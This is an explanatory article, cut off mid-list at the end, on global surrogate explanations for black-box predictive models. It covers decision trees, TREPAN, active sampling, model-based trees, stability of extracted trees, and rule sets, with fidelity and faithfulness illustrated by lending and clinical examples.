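# Global Surrogate Explanations: Summarising a Black-Box Model with Trees, Rules and Clusters

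## What a global surrogate is

A global surrogate is a simple model, such as a short decision tree or a few if-then rules, that imitates the outputs of a complex predictive model. People who cannot follow the complex model can read the simple one instead. The technique belongs to explainable AI, the field that tries to make machine-learning systems understandable to the people who build, use or regulate them. Building a surrogate requires only a set of inputs and a way to get the complex model's output for each.

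A bank might use a machine-learning model to predict which borrowers will default. The model takes in each applicant's income, existing debt, years in the current job and a few dozen other facts, and returns a probability of default. If it averages the votes of five hundred decision trees, or if the vendor that sold it keeps its workings secret, the model is a *black box*. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, use the term for models whose internals are inaccessible, so that an outsider can only feed in inputs and observe outputs. People also commonly use it for models whose internals are accessible but too complex to follow.

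An applicant whom the bank turns down wants to know about one decision. The bank's head of risk and its regulator want to know how the model treats applicants in general: which facts affect its predictions, at what level of debt the prediction changes, and whether a long spell in one job ever counts against someone. Even with thousands of explanations of single decisions, they would have to work out the general pattern themselves. In medicine, too, Liu and Yang (2026) write in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* that a clinician or regulator facing a prediction model wants to know what it computes, where it is wrong and whether its unexpected patterns are real. They add that a commercial model is often no more than an interface that returns predictions. A readable summary can help people find where a model is wrong. In *Interpreting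 Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) built decision trees to approximate complex models, including a predictor of diabetes risk, and reading the trees revealed a causal problem that a physician confirmed.

An explanation is *global* if it describes the model over all its inputs, and *local* if it describes a single prediction or its surroundings. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) counts LIME among the best-known local methods. LIME makes altered copies of one applicant, runs the model on them and fits a small linear formula to the results. Explaining one prediction is easier than explaining the whole model, because even a sharply curved boundary between "repay" and "default" looks nearly straight from close up. Poyiadzi and colleagues treat local and global as the two ends of a scale, where a surrogate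 that describes a wider region must be more complex to reach the same agreement with the model. A very narrow explanation, though, is of little use for the next applicant. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) describes the drawback of a wide one as smoothing away distinct regimes. If the bank's model relies on savings for the self-employed and on salary for everyone else, a short summary may blend the two into a rule that fits neither group.

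### The basic recipe

Building a global surrogate takes four steps.

1. *Choose the inputs.* The bank can use the applications on which the model's makers trained it, newer applications, or artificial ones that a program generates. The inputs on which the builder queries the black box, whether to fit the surrogate or to test it, make up the *query distribution*.
2. *Record the black box's outputs.* Someone runs every input through the model and stores the result. Whether the borrower in fact repaid plays no part.
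3. *Fit a readable model to those outputs.* Ordinary training uses true outcomes as the labels to learn. Here the black box's outputs take their place.
4. *Measure agreement on inputs held back from the fitting.* A surrogate can pick up accidents of the particular inputs used to fit it, so agreement on those same inputs flatters it.

The third step involves a compromise. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, write it as

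$$\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; L(g, f) + \lambda R(g)$$

where *f* is the black box, *g* the surrogate and $\mathcal{G}$ the class of readable models under consideration, for instance all decision trees. *L* is the disagreement between the two models, *R* is a penalty for size, such as the number of leaves in the tree, and λ sets how much agreement the builder will give up for brevity. With a large λ the result is a tiny tree that follows the black box loosely. With λ near zero it can be a tree too big for anyone to read.

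In the second step, the builder also has to choose whether to record the model's predicted classes or its predicted probabilities. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, calls these hard labels and soft targets. Suppose the bank's model puts one applicant's risk of default at 0.51 and another's at 0.99. If the builder records only the predicted class, both applicants are labelled "default", and the surrogate cannot learn that the first case was borderline.

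Liu and Yang's study of stroke patients follows this recipe. They trained four kinds of model, from logistic regression to a neural network, to predict death or disability from 25 facts recorded when a patient entered a large trial. For each of the 32 models they examined, they recorded its outputs for the 11,749 patients who entered earliest and fitted an additive formula of 42 terms to those outputs by least squares. They then compared the formula with the model on the 7,686 patients who entered later. The average R² (defined below) was 0.959, where 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model given only a description of the inputs and a tool that returned predictions, wrote formulas that reached 0.976, but these had a median of 128 terms, which is long for a formula meant to be readable. Neither R² value depends on what happened to the later patients.

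The inputs need to be chosen carefully. Real records describe people who exist. Artificial records are easy to generate and can fill gaps in the data, but a careless generator produces nonsense. Burger, working on local explanations, added random noise to real records from a census dataset, and about 73% of the resulting records broke a physical limit, for example with a negative capital gain or a working week of more than 168 hours. Preserving the correlations between the features did not help. A surrogate fitted to such records uses part of its limited size to describe how the black box treats impossible people, and testing it on similar records raises its score for doing so. Burger therefore separates the distribution used for fitting from the one used for evaluation. The two need not match, but the evaluation distribution should resemble the cases the explanation is meant for.

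### Fidelity

*Fidelity* is the measured agreement between surrogate and black box on a stated set of inputs. In symbols,

$$\text{fidelity}(g, f) = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu}\big[\text{loss}(g(x), f(x))\big]$$

where μ is the distribution from which the test inputs *x* come and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that distribution. If both models output a class, the usual loss is 0 when they agree and 1 when they differ, and fidelity is then the share of inputs on which they give the same answer. Balagopalan and colleagues define it in nearly the same way, as the average over a set of data points of some performance metric that compares the two outputs. The subscript μ matters: the same tree can have a fidelity of 95% on last year's applicants and 70% on applicants from a region new to the bank, so a percentage without its inputs is only half a result. Even with the inputs stated, the figure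 is an average, and an average can conceal groups for whom the surrogate is poor.

For numerical outputs, such as a probability or a predicted price, a raw average error is hard to interpret without knowing how much the outputs vary in the first place. The usual measure is therefore R²:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \big(g(x_i) - f(x_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i \big(f(x_i) - \bar{f}\,\big)^2}$$

Here $\bar{f}$ is the mean of the black box's outputs on the test inputs. The numerator is the sum of the surrogate's squared errors, and the denominator is the same sum for a constant surrogate that always returns $\bar{f}$. An R² of 1 means exact agreement, 0 means no improvement on the constant, and a negative value means the surrogate is worse than the constant. Burger generalises this as Target-Model Skill, which allows any explicit reference predictor in place of the constant.

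Software does not always compute this formula. According to the help page *Decision tree surrogate model* (R Documentation), a surrogate function in the R package iml reports one minus the ratio of the variance of the prediction differences to the variance of the black box's predictions. The two versions differ when a surrogate is off by a constant. Suppose the black box gives four applicants default risks of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the surrogate gives 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The squared errors sum to 0.04 and the denominator is 0.20, so R² is 0.80. But the differences are all 0.1, so their variance is zero and the package's version is 1. A reader who cares about the level of risk, and not just the ranking of applicants, would want the 0.80.

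### Fidelity and accuracy

*Accuracy* is agreement with the true outcomes. The recipe never uses true outcomes, so a surrogate that copies a bad model well has high fidelity but low accuracy. In the invented case below, a bank runs its model on ten old loans whose outcomes it knows. The surrogate is a tree with a single split, which predicts default if debt exceeds 40% of income.

| Loan | Debt as share of income | Black box | Surrogate | True outcome | Surrogate matches black box | Surrogate matches outcome |
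|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | repay | repay | repaid | yes | yes |
| 2 | 18% | repay | repay | defaulted | yes | no |
| 3 | 25% | repay | repay | repaid | yes | yes |
| 4 | 31% | repay | repay | defaulted | yes | no |
| 5 | 38% | default | repay | repaid | no | yes |
| 6 | 44% | default | default | repaid | yes | no |
| 7 | 52% | default | default | defaulted | yes | yes |
| 8 | 58% | default | default | repaid | yes | no |
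| 9 | 63% | default | default | repaid | yes | no |
| 10 | 71% | default | default | repaid | yes | no |

The surrogate agrees with the black box on nine of the ten loans, a fidelity of 90%. It predicts the actual outcome correctly for four, an accuracy of 40%, and the black box makes the same six errors. The two disagree only on loan 5, where the surrogate loses fidelity because it is right and the black box is wrong. The tree is useless for making lending decisions, but it describes the bank's model quite well on these ten loans. It would let the head of risk see that the model relies on a debt threshold that has little to do with who repays.

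Liu and Yang's models are a real example. They deliberately built an error, such as a reversed risk factor, into 24 of the 32 models, and the average fidelity of 0.976 includes those 24. A surrogate that left out the error would have scored worse. Outside the laboratory, Vidal and Ferry point to tools for predicting whether defendants will reoffend that were opaque and no more accurate or fair than the judgement of non-experts. A perfect surrogate for such a tool would be a readable account of a mediocre predictor. A court might well want that account, as long as nobody took the surrogate's fidelity as evidence that the predictions were sound.

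### Fidelity and faithfulness

*Faithfulness* is a stronger property than fidelity, and it is usually what people want from a summary. A surrogate is faithful if what a reader learns from it about the black box is true, including which features the black box uses and how it behaves on untested inputs. Fidelity is evidence of faithfulness but does not prove it.

Suppose the bank's model penalises applicants from certain postcodes and ignores income. In the bank's records, low earners happen to live in those postcodes, so a tree that splits on income may match the model on 95 applicants in 100. Anyone who reads the tree will wrongly conclude that the model judges people by what they earn, and will miss the postcode penalty, which a regulator would most want to know about. The tree would disagree with the model about a high earner in a penalised postcode, but if the records contain few such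 people, these disagreements will barely lower the fidelity score.

Vidal and Ferry distinguish the common kind of surrogate, which has to match the black box only on a finite set of instances, from a rarer kind that has to match it on every possible input. Surrogates of the second kind exist for some models, but even deciding whether one decision tree is equivalent to a given collection of trees is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases. Nearly all surrogates are therefore of the first kind, and their builders extrapolate from the instances they checked to other inputs.

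Some of the literature passes over the difference. Bastani and colleagues wrote that a decision tree, as long as it is a good approximation, "mirrors the computation performed by the blackbox model". The postcode example shows why that does not follow. Their *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017) makes the more defensible claim that a good approximation reflects statistical properties of the complex model. Research on evaluation also pays more attention to outputs than to reasons. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 362 publications that propose ways of scoring explanations, and found 34 that compare a surrogate's outputs with the black box's and three that compare the two models' reasons. These counts cover proposals of new measures, not how often people use them. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026), which studied the use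 of one language model as a stand-in for another, found that models which agree on an answer often disagree on which parts of the text drove it.

The terminology is also inconsistent. Liu and Yang call their R² "faithfulness". Dembinsky and colleagues use "fidelity" for how well an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning, while Poyiadzi and colleagues use "fidelity" and "accuracy" interchangeably for agreement with the black box. Anyone comparing results across papers has to check which quantity was computed.

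### Origins and forms

Engineers have long used "surrogate" for a fast formula that replaces a slow simulation. The explanatory use grew out of work in the 1990s on extracting rules from neural networks, which by then could predict well but didn't show users how they reached their predictions. One of the oldest papers in Dembinsky and colleagues' list of output comparisons, from 1995, is by Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik, whose TREPAN method turned a trained network into a decision tree. Later researchers applied the approach to other opaque models. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) covers trees that mimic neural networks, some of them evolved by genetic programming, and trees that mimic large collections of trees. Several methods for mimicking collections also use the collection's internal structure, so they need more access than a pure black box allows.

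Any model that people can read can serve as a surrogate, including the additive formulas of the stroke study. Three forms are especially easy to show to a non-specialist. A decision tree reaches a prediction through a sequence of yes-or-no questions. A set of rules consists of separate if-then statements, such as "if debt exceeds 40% of income and the job is less than a year old, predict default", and in some versions the reader can interpret each rule on its own. A clustering sorts the inputs into a few groups and describes each by its typical members and the black box's usual output for them.

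## Approximating a model with a decision tree

A surrogate tree grows like an ordinary decision tree, except that its labels are the black box's predictions. Suppose the bank runs its model on 1,000 past applications and the model predicts default for 300 of them. A standard tree-growing program such as CART (1984) starts with all 1,000 applications in one group, the root node. It tries every feature and every threshold, keeps the split that makes the labels within the two resulting groups most uniform, and then repeats the process on each group. The groups left unsplit at the end are the leaves, and each leaf predicts its most common class.

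CART usually measures uniformity by the Gini impurity. If the black box predicts default for a share *p* of a group, the impurity is

$$H = 1 - p^2 - (1-p)^2 = 2p(1-p)$$

which is 0 when all the predictions in the group agree and 0.5 when they divide evenly. At the root, *p* is 0.3 and *H* is 0.42. Splitting at a debt of 40% of income might give 400 applications with *p* = 0.6 and 600 with *p* = 0.1. Their impurities are 0.48 and 0.18, and the average, weighted by group size, is 0.30. Splitting on whether the applicant has held the job for less than a year might give 300 applications with *p* = 0.5 and 700 with *p* ≈ 0.21, for an average of 0.39. Debt lowers the impurity more, so it becomes the top split.

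This procedure is greedy because it chooses the best split at each step without considering how it limits later splits, so the finished tree may not be the best one of its size. Vidal and Ferry point out that solvers that search for optimal trees would also work for surrogates, with the black box's outputs in place of the true labels. If the black box is a collection of trees, another method can build a single tree that gives the same output on every input.

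A more practical problem is that each split leaves less data for the next. If every split halves its group, 1,000 applications become 500, then 250, and after five splits about 31. With a few dozen features and many thresholds to choose from, some split will separate 31 applications neatly by chance, and it will then fail on new ones. The lower part of an ordinary tree is therefore often unreliable. Someone building a surrogate can get more data by inventing applicants and running the bank's model on them, if they have access to it. This wouldn't work for an ordinary tree that predicts repayment, because nobody can find out whether an invented applicant would have repaid.

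### TREPAN

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) introduced TREPAN to explain neural networks. The algorithm needs only a network's outputs, so it would work on any other black box. At every node, it can generate new cases and use the network to label them. Suppose a node contains applicants whose debt exceeds 40% of income and who have held their job for less than a year. TREPAN generates more applicants who meet both conditions, drawing each feature's value from its distribution in the training data, and runs the network on them. It uses at least 1,000 real and generated cases to choose each split, so splits near the bottom of the tree aren't based on only a few cases.

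TREPAN draws each feature separately, ignoring correlations, so it can generate impossible records, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years in the same job.

TREPAN's splits can also combine several conditions. An *m-of-n* split lists *n* conditions and sends an input down one branch if at least *m* of them hold, for example at least two of "debt above 40%", "less than a year in the job" and "a missed payment last year". An ordinary tree needs five splits to express that. The program builds an m-of-n split by starting with the best single condition and adding others one at a time, either keeping *m* fixed or raising it by one, as long as the split improves. These splits can make a tree shorter, but not necessarily easier to read. Renard, Woloszko and colleagues (2019) object in *Concept Tree* that people struggle to hold all the combinations in mind, and ten different sets of three conditions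 can satisfy a 3-of-5 split. In their test on American economic data, TREPAN trees with single-condition splits matched a random forest (a collection of decision trees that vote) on 74% of cases, and trees that allowed up to five conditions per split matched it on 71%, a difference well within random variation.

Many tree programs finish one branch before they start the next. TREPAN instead expands whichever node offers the most room for improvement, which it scores as

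$$f(n) = \text{reach}(n) \times \big(1 - \text{fidelity}(n)\big)$$

TREPAN first splits the node with the highest reach × (1 − fidelity), where reach is the estimated fraction of all inputs that arrive at the node and fidelity is the tree's agreement with the network on those inputs. A node with reach 0.4 and fidelity 0.9 scores 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, and one with reach 0.1 and fidelity 0.5 scores 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so TREPAN splits the smaller node first. Each score estimates the fraction of all inputs that arrive at the node and are classified differently by the tree and the network. The scores of all the leaves add up to the tree's total disagreement with the network. The order matters because Craven and Shavlik stopped at 15 internal nodes to keep the trees readable, and a limited number of splits should go where the most errors are. However, a node that few inputs reach can go unsplit for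 a long time, however badly the tree describes those inputs.

The program turns a node into a leaf early if it is very likely that nearly all inputs there belong to one class. In the experiments, it kept querying the network until the probability that the main class covered at least 95% of the node's inputs rose above 95%.

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on networks with at most one layer of hidden units, trained for four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters (stretches of DNA where gene copying begins), finding protein-coding regions in DNA, and predicting the party of members of Congress from their votes. They compared TREPAN's trees with those of C4.5, a standard program that learns from the true labels.

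| Task | Features | Examples | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Internal nodes, C4.5 / TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 13 | 303 | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 / 11.8 |
| Promoters | 57 | 468 | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 / 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 64 | 20,000 | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 / 10.0 |
| Voting | 15 | 435 | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 / 11.2 |

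The trees copied from the networks predicted the true outcomes better than the trees trained on those outcomes, probably because they had extra labelled cases to learn from. The difference was statistically significant in three of the four tasks. These fidelities were measured on real records that the program had not seen, so the invented cases did not inflate them.

On the promoter task, the tree is nearly as accurate as the network, but the two disagree on 14.3% of the examples. Because there are only two classes, one model must be right whenever they disagree. The accuracy and disagreement rates imply that the tree was right and the network wrong on nearly 6% of the examples, all of which count against the tree's fidelity.

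### Active sampling from a fitted distribution

Bastani and colleagues also generate data inside each node, but they replace TREPAN's feature-by-feature draws with samples from a model of the whole population. They fit a mixture of Gaussians to the training inputs, which treats the population as several overlapping groups, each with its own centre and spread. Features vary independently within a group, but the groups have different centres. One group might contain young applicants with short job histories, and another older applicants with long ones. The mixture can therefore preserve some of the correlation between features that TREPAN loses.

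The conditions on the way to a node confine each feature *i* to an interval from $s_i$ to $t_i$. To generate an input for the node, the program first works out how much of each cloud falls inside those intervals:

$$w_j = \phi_j \prod_i q_{ji}$$

Here $\phi_j$ is the weight of cloud *j* in the population, and $q_{ji}$ is the share of its bell curve for feature *i* that lies between $s_i$ and $t_i$. The shares multiply because the features are independent within a cloud. The program then picks clouds in proportion to $w_j$. If two clouds have equal weight and the node contains 1% of one and 9% of the other, the program takes a tenth of its draws from the first cloud and the rest from the second. For each draw, it samples every feature from the chosen cloud's bell curve, cut off at $s_i$ and $t_i$, so every draw lands in the node. An older method, born-again trees, draws from the entire population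 and discards draws that fall outside the node. At a node that one input in a thousand reaches, it makes about a thousand draws for each one it keeps.

Bastani and colleagues also proved a convergence theorem. Let $T^*$ be the tree that the greedy procedure would build with unlimited samples from the fitted distribution. For any tolerance ε and failure probability δ, a large enough number of samples per node ensures that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the extracted tree agrees with $T^*$ on at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs. The proof assumes that the distribution has a bounded, continuous density on a bounded range, and that no two splits tie for best. The theorem guarantees agreement only with $T^*$, so a 16-leaf tree can match $T^*$ perfectly and still approximate the black box poorly. The theorem also does not specify how many samples are needed.

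Bastani and colleagues tested their method mainly on a random forest that predicts the risk of type 2 diabetes from 384 features, mostly diagnoses and prescriptions. They had only 404 patients for training, so a 16-leaf tree grown from those patients alone would have about 25 per leaf. They also tested it on a controller for cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. They measured fidelity by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1, using the black box's outputs as the right answers. On both tasks, and at every tree size they tried, their trees scored higher than CART trees and born-again trees. The method also beat CART on all twelve further problems. For random forests, the smallest gain in F1 was on a skin-disease dataset (0.970 against 0.967) and the largest was on a prostate-cancer dataset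 (0.900 against 0.818) with only 97 patients, where extra samples should help most.

One branch of the diabetes tree made no medical sense. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, it classed those with any of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection, as low risk and the rest as high risk. A physician confirmed that these conditions have no known connection with diabetes, and suggested that patients with any diagnosis on file had seen a doctor in the past year, who may have recommended steps that lowered their risk. The records fit this explanation, since patients in the group with no earlier visits had a significantly higher rate of diabetes than those with one. A hospital that used the forest to decide who needs preventive care might withdraw that care from the patients it was helping.

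A ranking of features by overall importance would not have revealed this, because none of the diagnoses in the branch was among the forest's top 40 features. Abdominal pain, for instance, had a correlation of 0.008 with high risk among all patients and −0.098 among those over 50 with high cholesterol. Bastani and colleagues also checked that the effect was present in the forest and in the data, which is the right way to treat any surprising finding from a surrogate.

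The cart-pole tree exposed a different fault. It used the cart's position on its track, which should not affect the best push. The simulation always began from a similar position, so position and speed were highly correlated in training, and the controller could use either. The controller might therefore fail from a new starting point. In a test, 46 graduate students answered questions at least as accurately with such trees as with rule-based summaries.

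### Trees with a formula in each leaf

An ordinary leaf returns a single value, which suits a model with sharp thresholds. If the bank's model instead raises the risk of default steadily with debt, the tree has to approximate the slope in steps, and each step needs its own leaf. A *model-based tree* puts a small additive formula in each leaf, so it needs splits only where the formula changes. For the bank that relies on savings for the self-employed and salary for everyone else, one split on employment status and two short formulas would be enough.

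In *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*, Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023) compared four algorithms of this kind, which differ mainly in how they choose a split. SLIM tries every possible split and fits formulas on both sides of each. GUIDE, MOB and CTree first use a statistical test to find the feature along which the current formula fits worst, then look for a threshold on that feature alone. This avoids the bias of exhaustive search towards features with many possible thresholds.

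The comparison used simulated data with three or four features, so the correct structure was known. One of the black boxes was XGBoost, a widely used method that adds up many small trees. In the first scenario, the effect of one numerical feature changed smoothly with the value of another. With comparable stopping settings, the four algorithms gave these results over 100 repetitions:

| Algorithm | How it chooses the feature to split on | Mean number of leaves (range) | R² on test data |
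|---|---|---|---|
| SLIM | tries every split | 14.3 (8–17) | 0.991 |
| GUIDE | tests the signs of the formula's errors | 14.2 (8–17) | 0.991 |
| MOB | tests whether the formula's coefficients are stable | 12.9 (11–15) | 0.991 |
| CTree | tests for association with the formula's errors or coefficients | 14.1 (11–17) | 0.990 |

The trees have similar fidelity, and most of their leaves add very little to it. With a stricter stopping rule, SLIM produced trees with an average of 2.3 leaves and an R² of 0.963. Someone who wants to understand the model may well prefer two formulas with an R² of 0.963 to fourteen with an R² of 0.991.

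In another scenario, a yes-or-no feature and a threshold divided the inputs into four groups, each with its own linear formula. At the same settings, SLIM and GUIDE always produced four leaves for the XGBoost model. MOB and CTree tended to split on a different feature and had lower fidelity despite using many more leaves. However, they were more stable when the data combined smooth and abrupt changes. Herbinger and colleagues measured stability by refitting each algorithm on new samples and checking how often two trees of the same size agreed on whether a pair of inputs belonged in the same leaf. They therefore recommend SLIM or GUIDE for finding subgroups, and MOB or CTree when numerical features interact smoothly, though they doubt whether a tree is the right form in the smooth case.

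When each leaf holds a formula, the number of leaves also understates how much the reader has to interpret. Four leaves with three coefficients each are easy to compare, but with the few dozen features of the bank's model, four leaves could hold more than a hundred coefficients unless the builder adds a penalty that removes most of them.

### Different trees for the same model

Two analysts who build surrogate trees for the same black box can get different trees, even if they use the same program and settings. In *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022) trained a random forest to predict whether a breast lesion is malignant. They fitted a tree of depth three to the same forest 100 times, each time using a fresh set of 1,000 artificial records. The two most common structures, with 44 and 20 trees, split first on whether the lesion had an irregular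 shape. The next two, with 18 and 9 trees, split first on whether it had a well-defined margin. A doctor who saw only one of these trees could therefore reach a different conclusion about which feature the forest uses first, depending on the random seed.

The cause is a near tie. If two candidate trees match the forest almost equally well, chance decides which one looks better on a given sample. For a single rival tree, the number of artificial records needed to make the choice repeatable is roughly

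$$n > \frac{2 z_\alpha^2 \sigma^2}{d^2}$$

where *d* is the difference between the two trees' average losses, σ is the standard deviation of that difference from one input to the next, and $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 if the analyst accepts a 5% chance of a different choice. With σ = 0.3 and *d* = 0.01, about 4,900 records are enough. If *d* is 0.002, it takes about 122,000. The closer the two trees are in fidelity, the harder it is to get the same one twice, which is why a fidelity score gives no warning of the problem.

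Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, measured how repeatable surrogate trees are and how closely they agree with the model. They fitted six-layer trees to fixed random forests on eight datasets, 100 times each. With a fixed number of artificial records, nine times the size of the training set, all 100 trees were different on five of the eight datasets (counting a changed threshold as a different tree). When the program could instead keep drawing records for each split, up to 500,000, until the best split stood out, the most common tree appeared 86 times in 100 on a depression questionnaire but only 13 times on a dataset about cars. Agreement with the forests was about 80% under either procedure, with no significant difference.

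Active sampling reduces instability but does not eliminate it. When Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the diabetes forest with 2,000 samples per node, 52% of corresponding nodes had the same feature and threshold, compared with 22% for born-again trees. With 20,000 samples per node, the figure rose to 67%. Their theorem rules out exact ties, but near ties are common enough to slow convergence.

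How much this matters depends on what the tree is used for. In the 2018 study, the surrogate used at most five of the questionnaire's 88 questions per patient and agreed with the forest about 90% of the time. If a clinic uses the tree itself for screening, the tree accurately describes how the clinic decides, and it matters little that another tree would have done as well. But if the tree is supposed to explain the forest, an arbitrary choice of questions is a defect. *On The Stability of Interpretable Models* (2018) similarly argues that a company accountable to an outside overseer for its black box needs an explanation that does not change with the sample or the company's own design choices.

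Some of the variation is harmless. In the 2022 study, the most common structure on a second dataset, about cell nuclei, appeared in only 11 of 100 refits. The frequent structures differed partly in whether they split first on a nucleus's radius or its perimeter, which are almost the same measurement. To handle this, Renard and colleagues sort correlated variables into named groups, such as "labour market" or "housing", and restrict each split to one group. The choice of variable within a group may still be arbitrary, but the reader can see which group the split belongs to. Their trees had a fidelity between 65% and 76%, similar to TREPAN's.

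A repeatable tree can still mislead when the competing features mean different things, as the shape and margin of a lesion do. The stabilising procedure of 2022 produced the same tree in all 100 runs on the lesion data. That tree was only slightly better than the alternative, but someone who sees it alone will not learn that a tree splitting first on the margin describes the forest almost as well. Refitting the tree a few dozen times and reporting how often each top split appears would give readers that information and take little computation.

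### Querying a surrogate tree

Answering a specific question by reading a tree from the top is slow, especially if the tree is large. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) presents a program of the same name that lets people run logical queries on a tree, whether the tree is the deployed model or a surrogate for it. The program translates each path from root to leaf into a set of linear inequalities. The user's facts and requirements take the same form, and a solver finds the cases that satisfy all of them.

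Suppose the bank's surrogate predicts default if debt exceeds 40% of income and income is below 30,000, and repayment otherwise. A loan officer can enter an applicant whose debt is 50% of income and leave the income blank. The program will return default for incomes below 30,000 and repayment for incomes of 30,000 or more. The officer can then fix the income at 25,000 and ask for the smallest change that would reverse the prediction, which is reducing the debt to 40%. The officer can also rule out useless advice by adding conditions, such as that age never decreases. A query can cover two trees at once to find changes that would work under both last year's model and this year's.

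ReasonX's answers are only as good as the surrogate tree. On five credit and income datasets, State and colleagues fitted surrogate trees of depth three to black-box classifiers and measured fidelities between 0.767 and 0.983. Where the surrogate disagrees with the black box about a person, ReasonX may return no answer, and on the dataset with the lowest fidelity it returned one for only 77% of the people tested. Deeper trees improve fidelity but make the explanations longer. On census income data, going from three levels to five raised fidelity from 0.921 to 0.948 and increased the average number of alternative rules per person from 4.3 to 14.4.

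ReasonX can check an individual answer by drawing 10,000 points from the region the answer describes and running the black box on them. This is more informative than the tree's overall fidelity because it tests the particular claim the user is about to rely on. However, ReasonX draws the points evenly across the region, so unlikely combinations of features count as much as common ones.

The check is particularly important for advice about the smallest change. On the census data, ReasonX proposed much smaller changes than DiCE, a tool that searches for such changes by querying the black box. But ReasonX measures the distance to the surrogate's boundary. If the cutoff in the bank's real model is a debt of 37%, an applicant who follows the surrogate and reduces their debt only to 40% will be turned down again.

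## Approximating a model with a set of rules

A decision set is an unordered collection of if-then rules, each readable on its own. Each path from a tree's root to a leaf is also a rule, but it must include the root's condition even when that condition doesn't matter for the cases that reach the leaf. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (Marques-Silva, 2023) describes a small tree in which one path tests five features, although two of them are enough to determine the prediction. A decision set can include the two-feature rule instead.

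In an ordered rule list, every rule after the first begins with "else if", so it applies only when none of the rules above it do. The tenth rule therefore has nine sets of exceptions. *Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) shows a list for diagnosing patients. The third rule in the list predicts diabetes for people aged 60 or over with a body mass index above a threshold, but it leaves out anyone at risk of depression and any smoker aged 50 or over with a respiratory illness, because earlier rules already cover them.

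Trees and lists have the advantage of giving every input exactly one prediction. In a decision set, an input may match two rules that predict different classes, or match no rule. The builder therefore has to add a tie-break for conflicts and a *default rule*, which gives the prediction when no other rule applies.

### Coverage, overlap and the default rule

Suppose the bank's model labels each applicant high or low risk, and someone summarises it with three rules:

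- A: if debt exceeds 40% of income and the applicant has held the job for less than a year, predict high risk.
- B: if the applicant missed a payment last year, predict high risk.
- C: if the applicant has held the job for at least five years, predict low risk.

| Applicant | Debt | Years in job | Missed payment | Black box | Rules that apply | Surrogate | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
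| 1 | 55% | 0.5 | no | high | A | high | yes |
| 2 | 62% | 0.5 | yes | high | A, B | high | yes |
| 3 | 45% | 0.8 | no | low | A | high | no |
| 4 | 20% | 3 | yes | high | B | high | yes |
| 5 | 35% | 8 | yes | low | B, C | low (tie-break) | yes |
| 6 | 15% | 12 | no | low | C | low | yes |
| 7 | 30% | 6 | no | low | C | low | yes |
| 8 | 25% | 2 | no | low | none | low (default rule) | yes |
| 9 | 50% | 3 | no | high | none | low (default rule) | no |
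| 10 | 10% | 1.5 | no | low | none | low (default rule) | yes |

Seven of the ten applicants meet at least one rule, so coverage is 70%. Applicants 2 and 5 each meet two rules, which agree for applicant 2 but conflict for applicant 5. A common tie-break is to use the rule that matches the black box more often. Rule B matches it on two of its three applicants and rule C on all three, so applicant 5 gets rule C's prediction, "low".

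The surrogate matches the black box on six of the seven applicants covered by a rule, a fidelity of 86%. If a missing prediction counts as a failure, fidelity over all ten applicants is 60%. The default rule labels the three uncovered applicants "low", the black box's most common label among them. This matches the black box on two of the three and raises fidelity over all ten to 80%.

All three figures are correct, but they measure different things, and the 80% includes matches from a default guess that explains nothing. With no rules, a default of "low" would match the black box on six applicants in ten. If the model labelled 95% of applicants low risk, an empty decision set with the same default would have a fidelity of 95%. Readers therefore need to know the coverage and the score of the default rule alone. In the 2016 experiments, Lakkaraju and colleagues found that between 14% and 22%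 of predictions came from the default or the tie-break.

### BETA and MUSE

Those decision sets were themselves predictive models, trained on true outcomes. *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar et al., 2017) adapted the idea to explain black boxes and called the method BETA. *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar et al., 2019) presented the method again as MUSE, with the same objective and search but more experiments.

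Both methods produce rules on two levels. An outer condition picks out a region of the inputs, and inner rules describe how the black box behaves there. In a BETA explanation of a neural network that predicts depression, one region was men under 50. For those in this region who had been depressed before, one inner rule predicted "healthy" if they had neither insomnia nor melancholy, and another predicted "depression" if they now had insomnia, melancholy and tiredness.

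The program first uses Apriori, a standard algorithm for finding frequent combinations, to list every combination of conditions, such as "female and at least 50 years old", that holds for at least 1% of the records. Each candidate rule consists of one combination as the region, another as the inner condition, and a class. With 100 combinations and two classes, there are 100 × 100 × 2 = 20,000 candidate rules.

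From these, the program tries to choose the set *R* with the highest value of

$$a\,\text{cover}(R) - b\,\text{disagreement}(R) - c\,\text{overlap}(R) - d\,\text{conditions}(R) - e\,\text{shared}(R)$$

where *a* to *e* are weights and the five quantities are:

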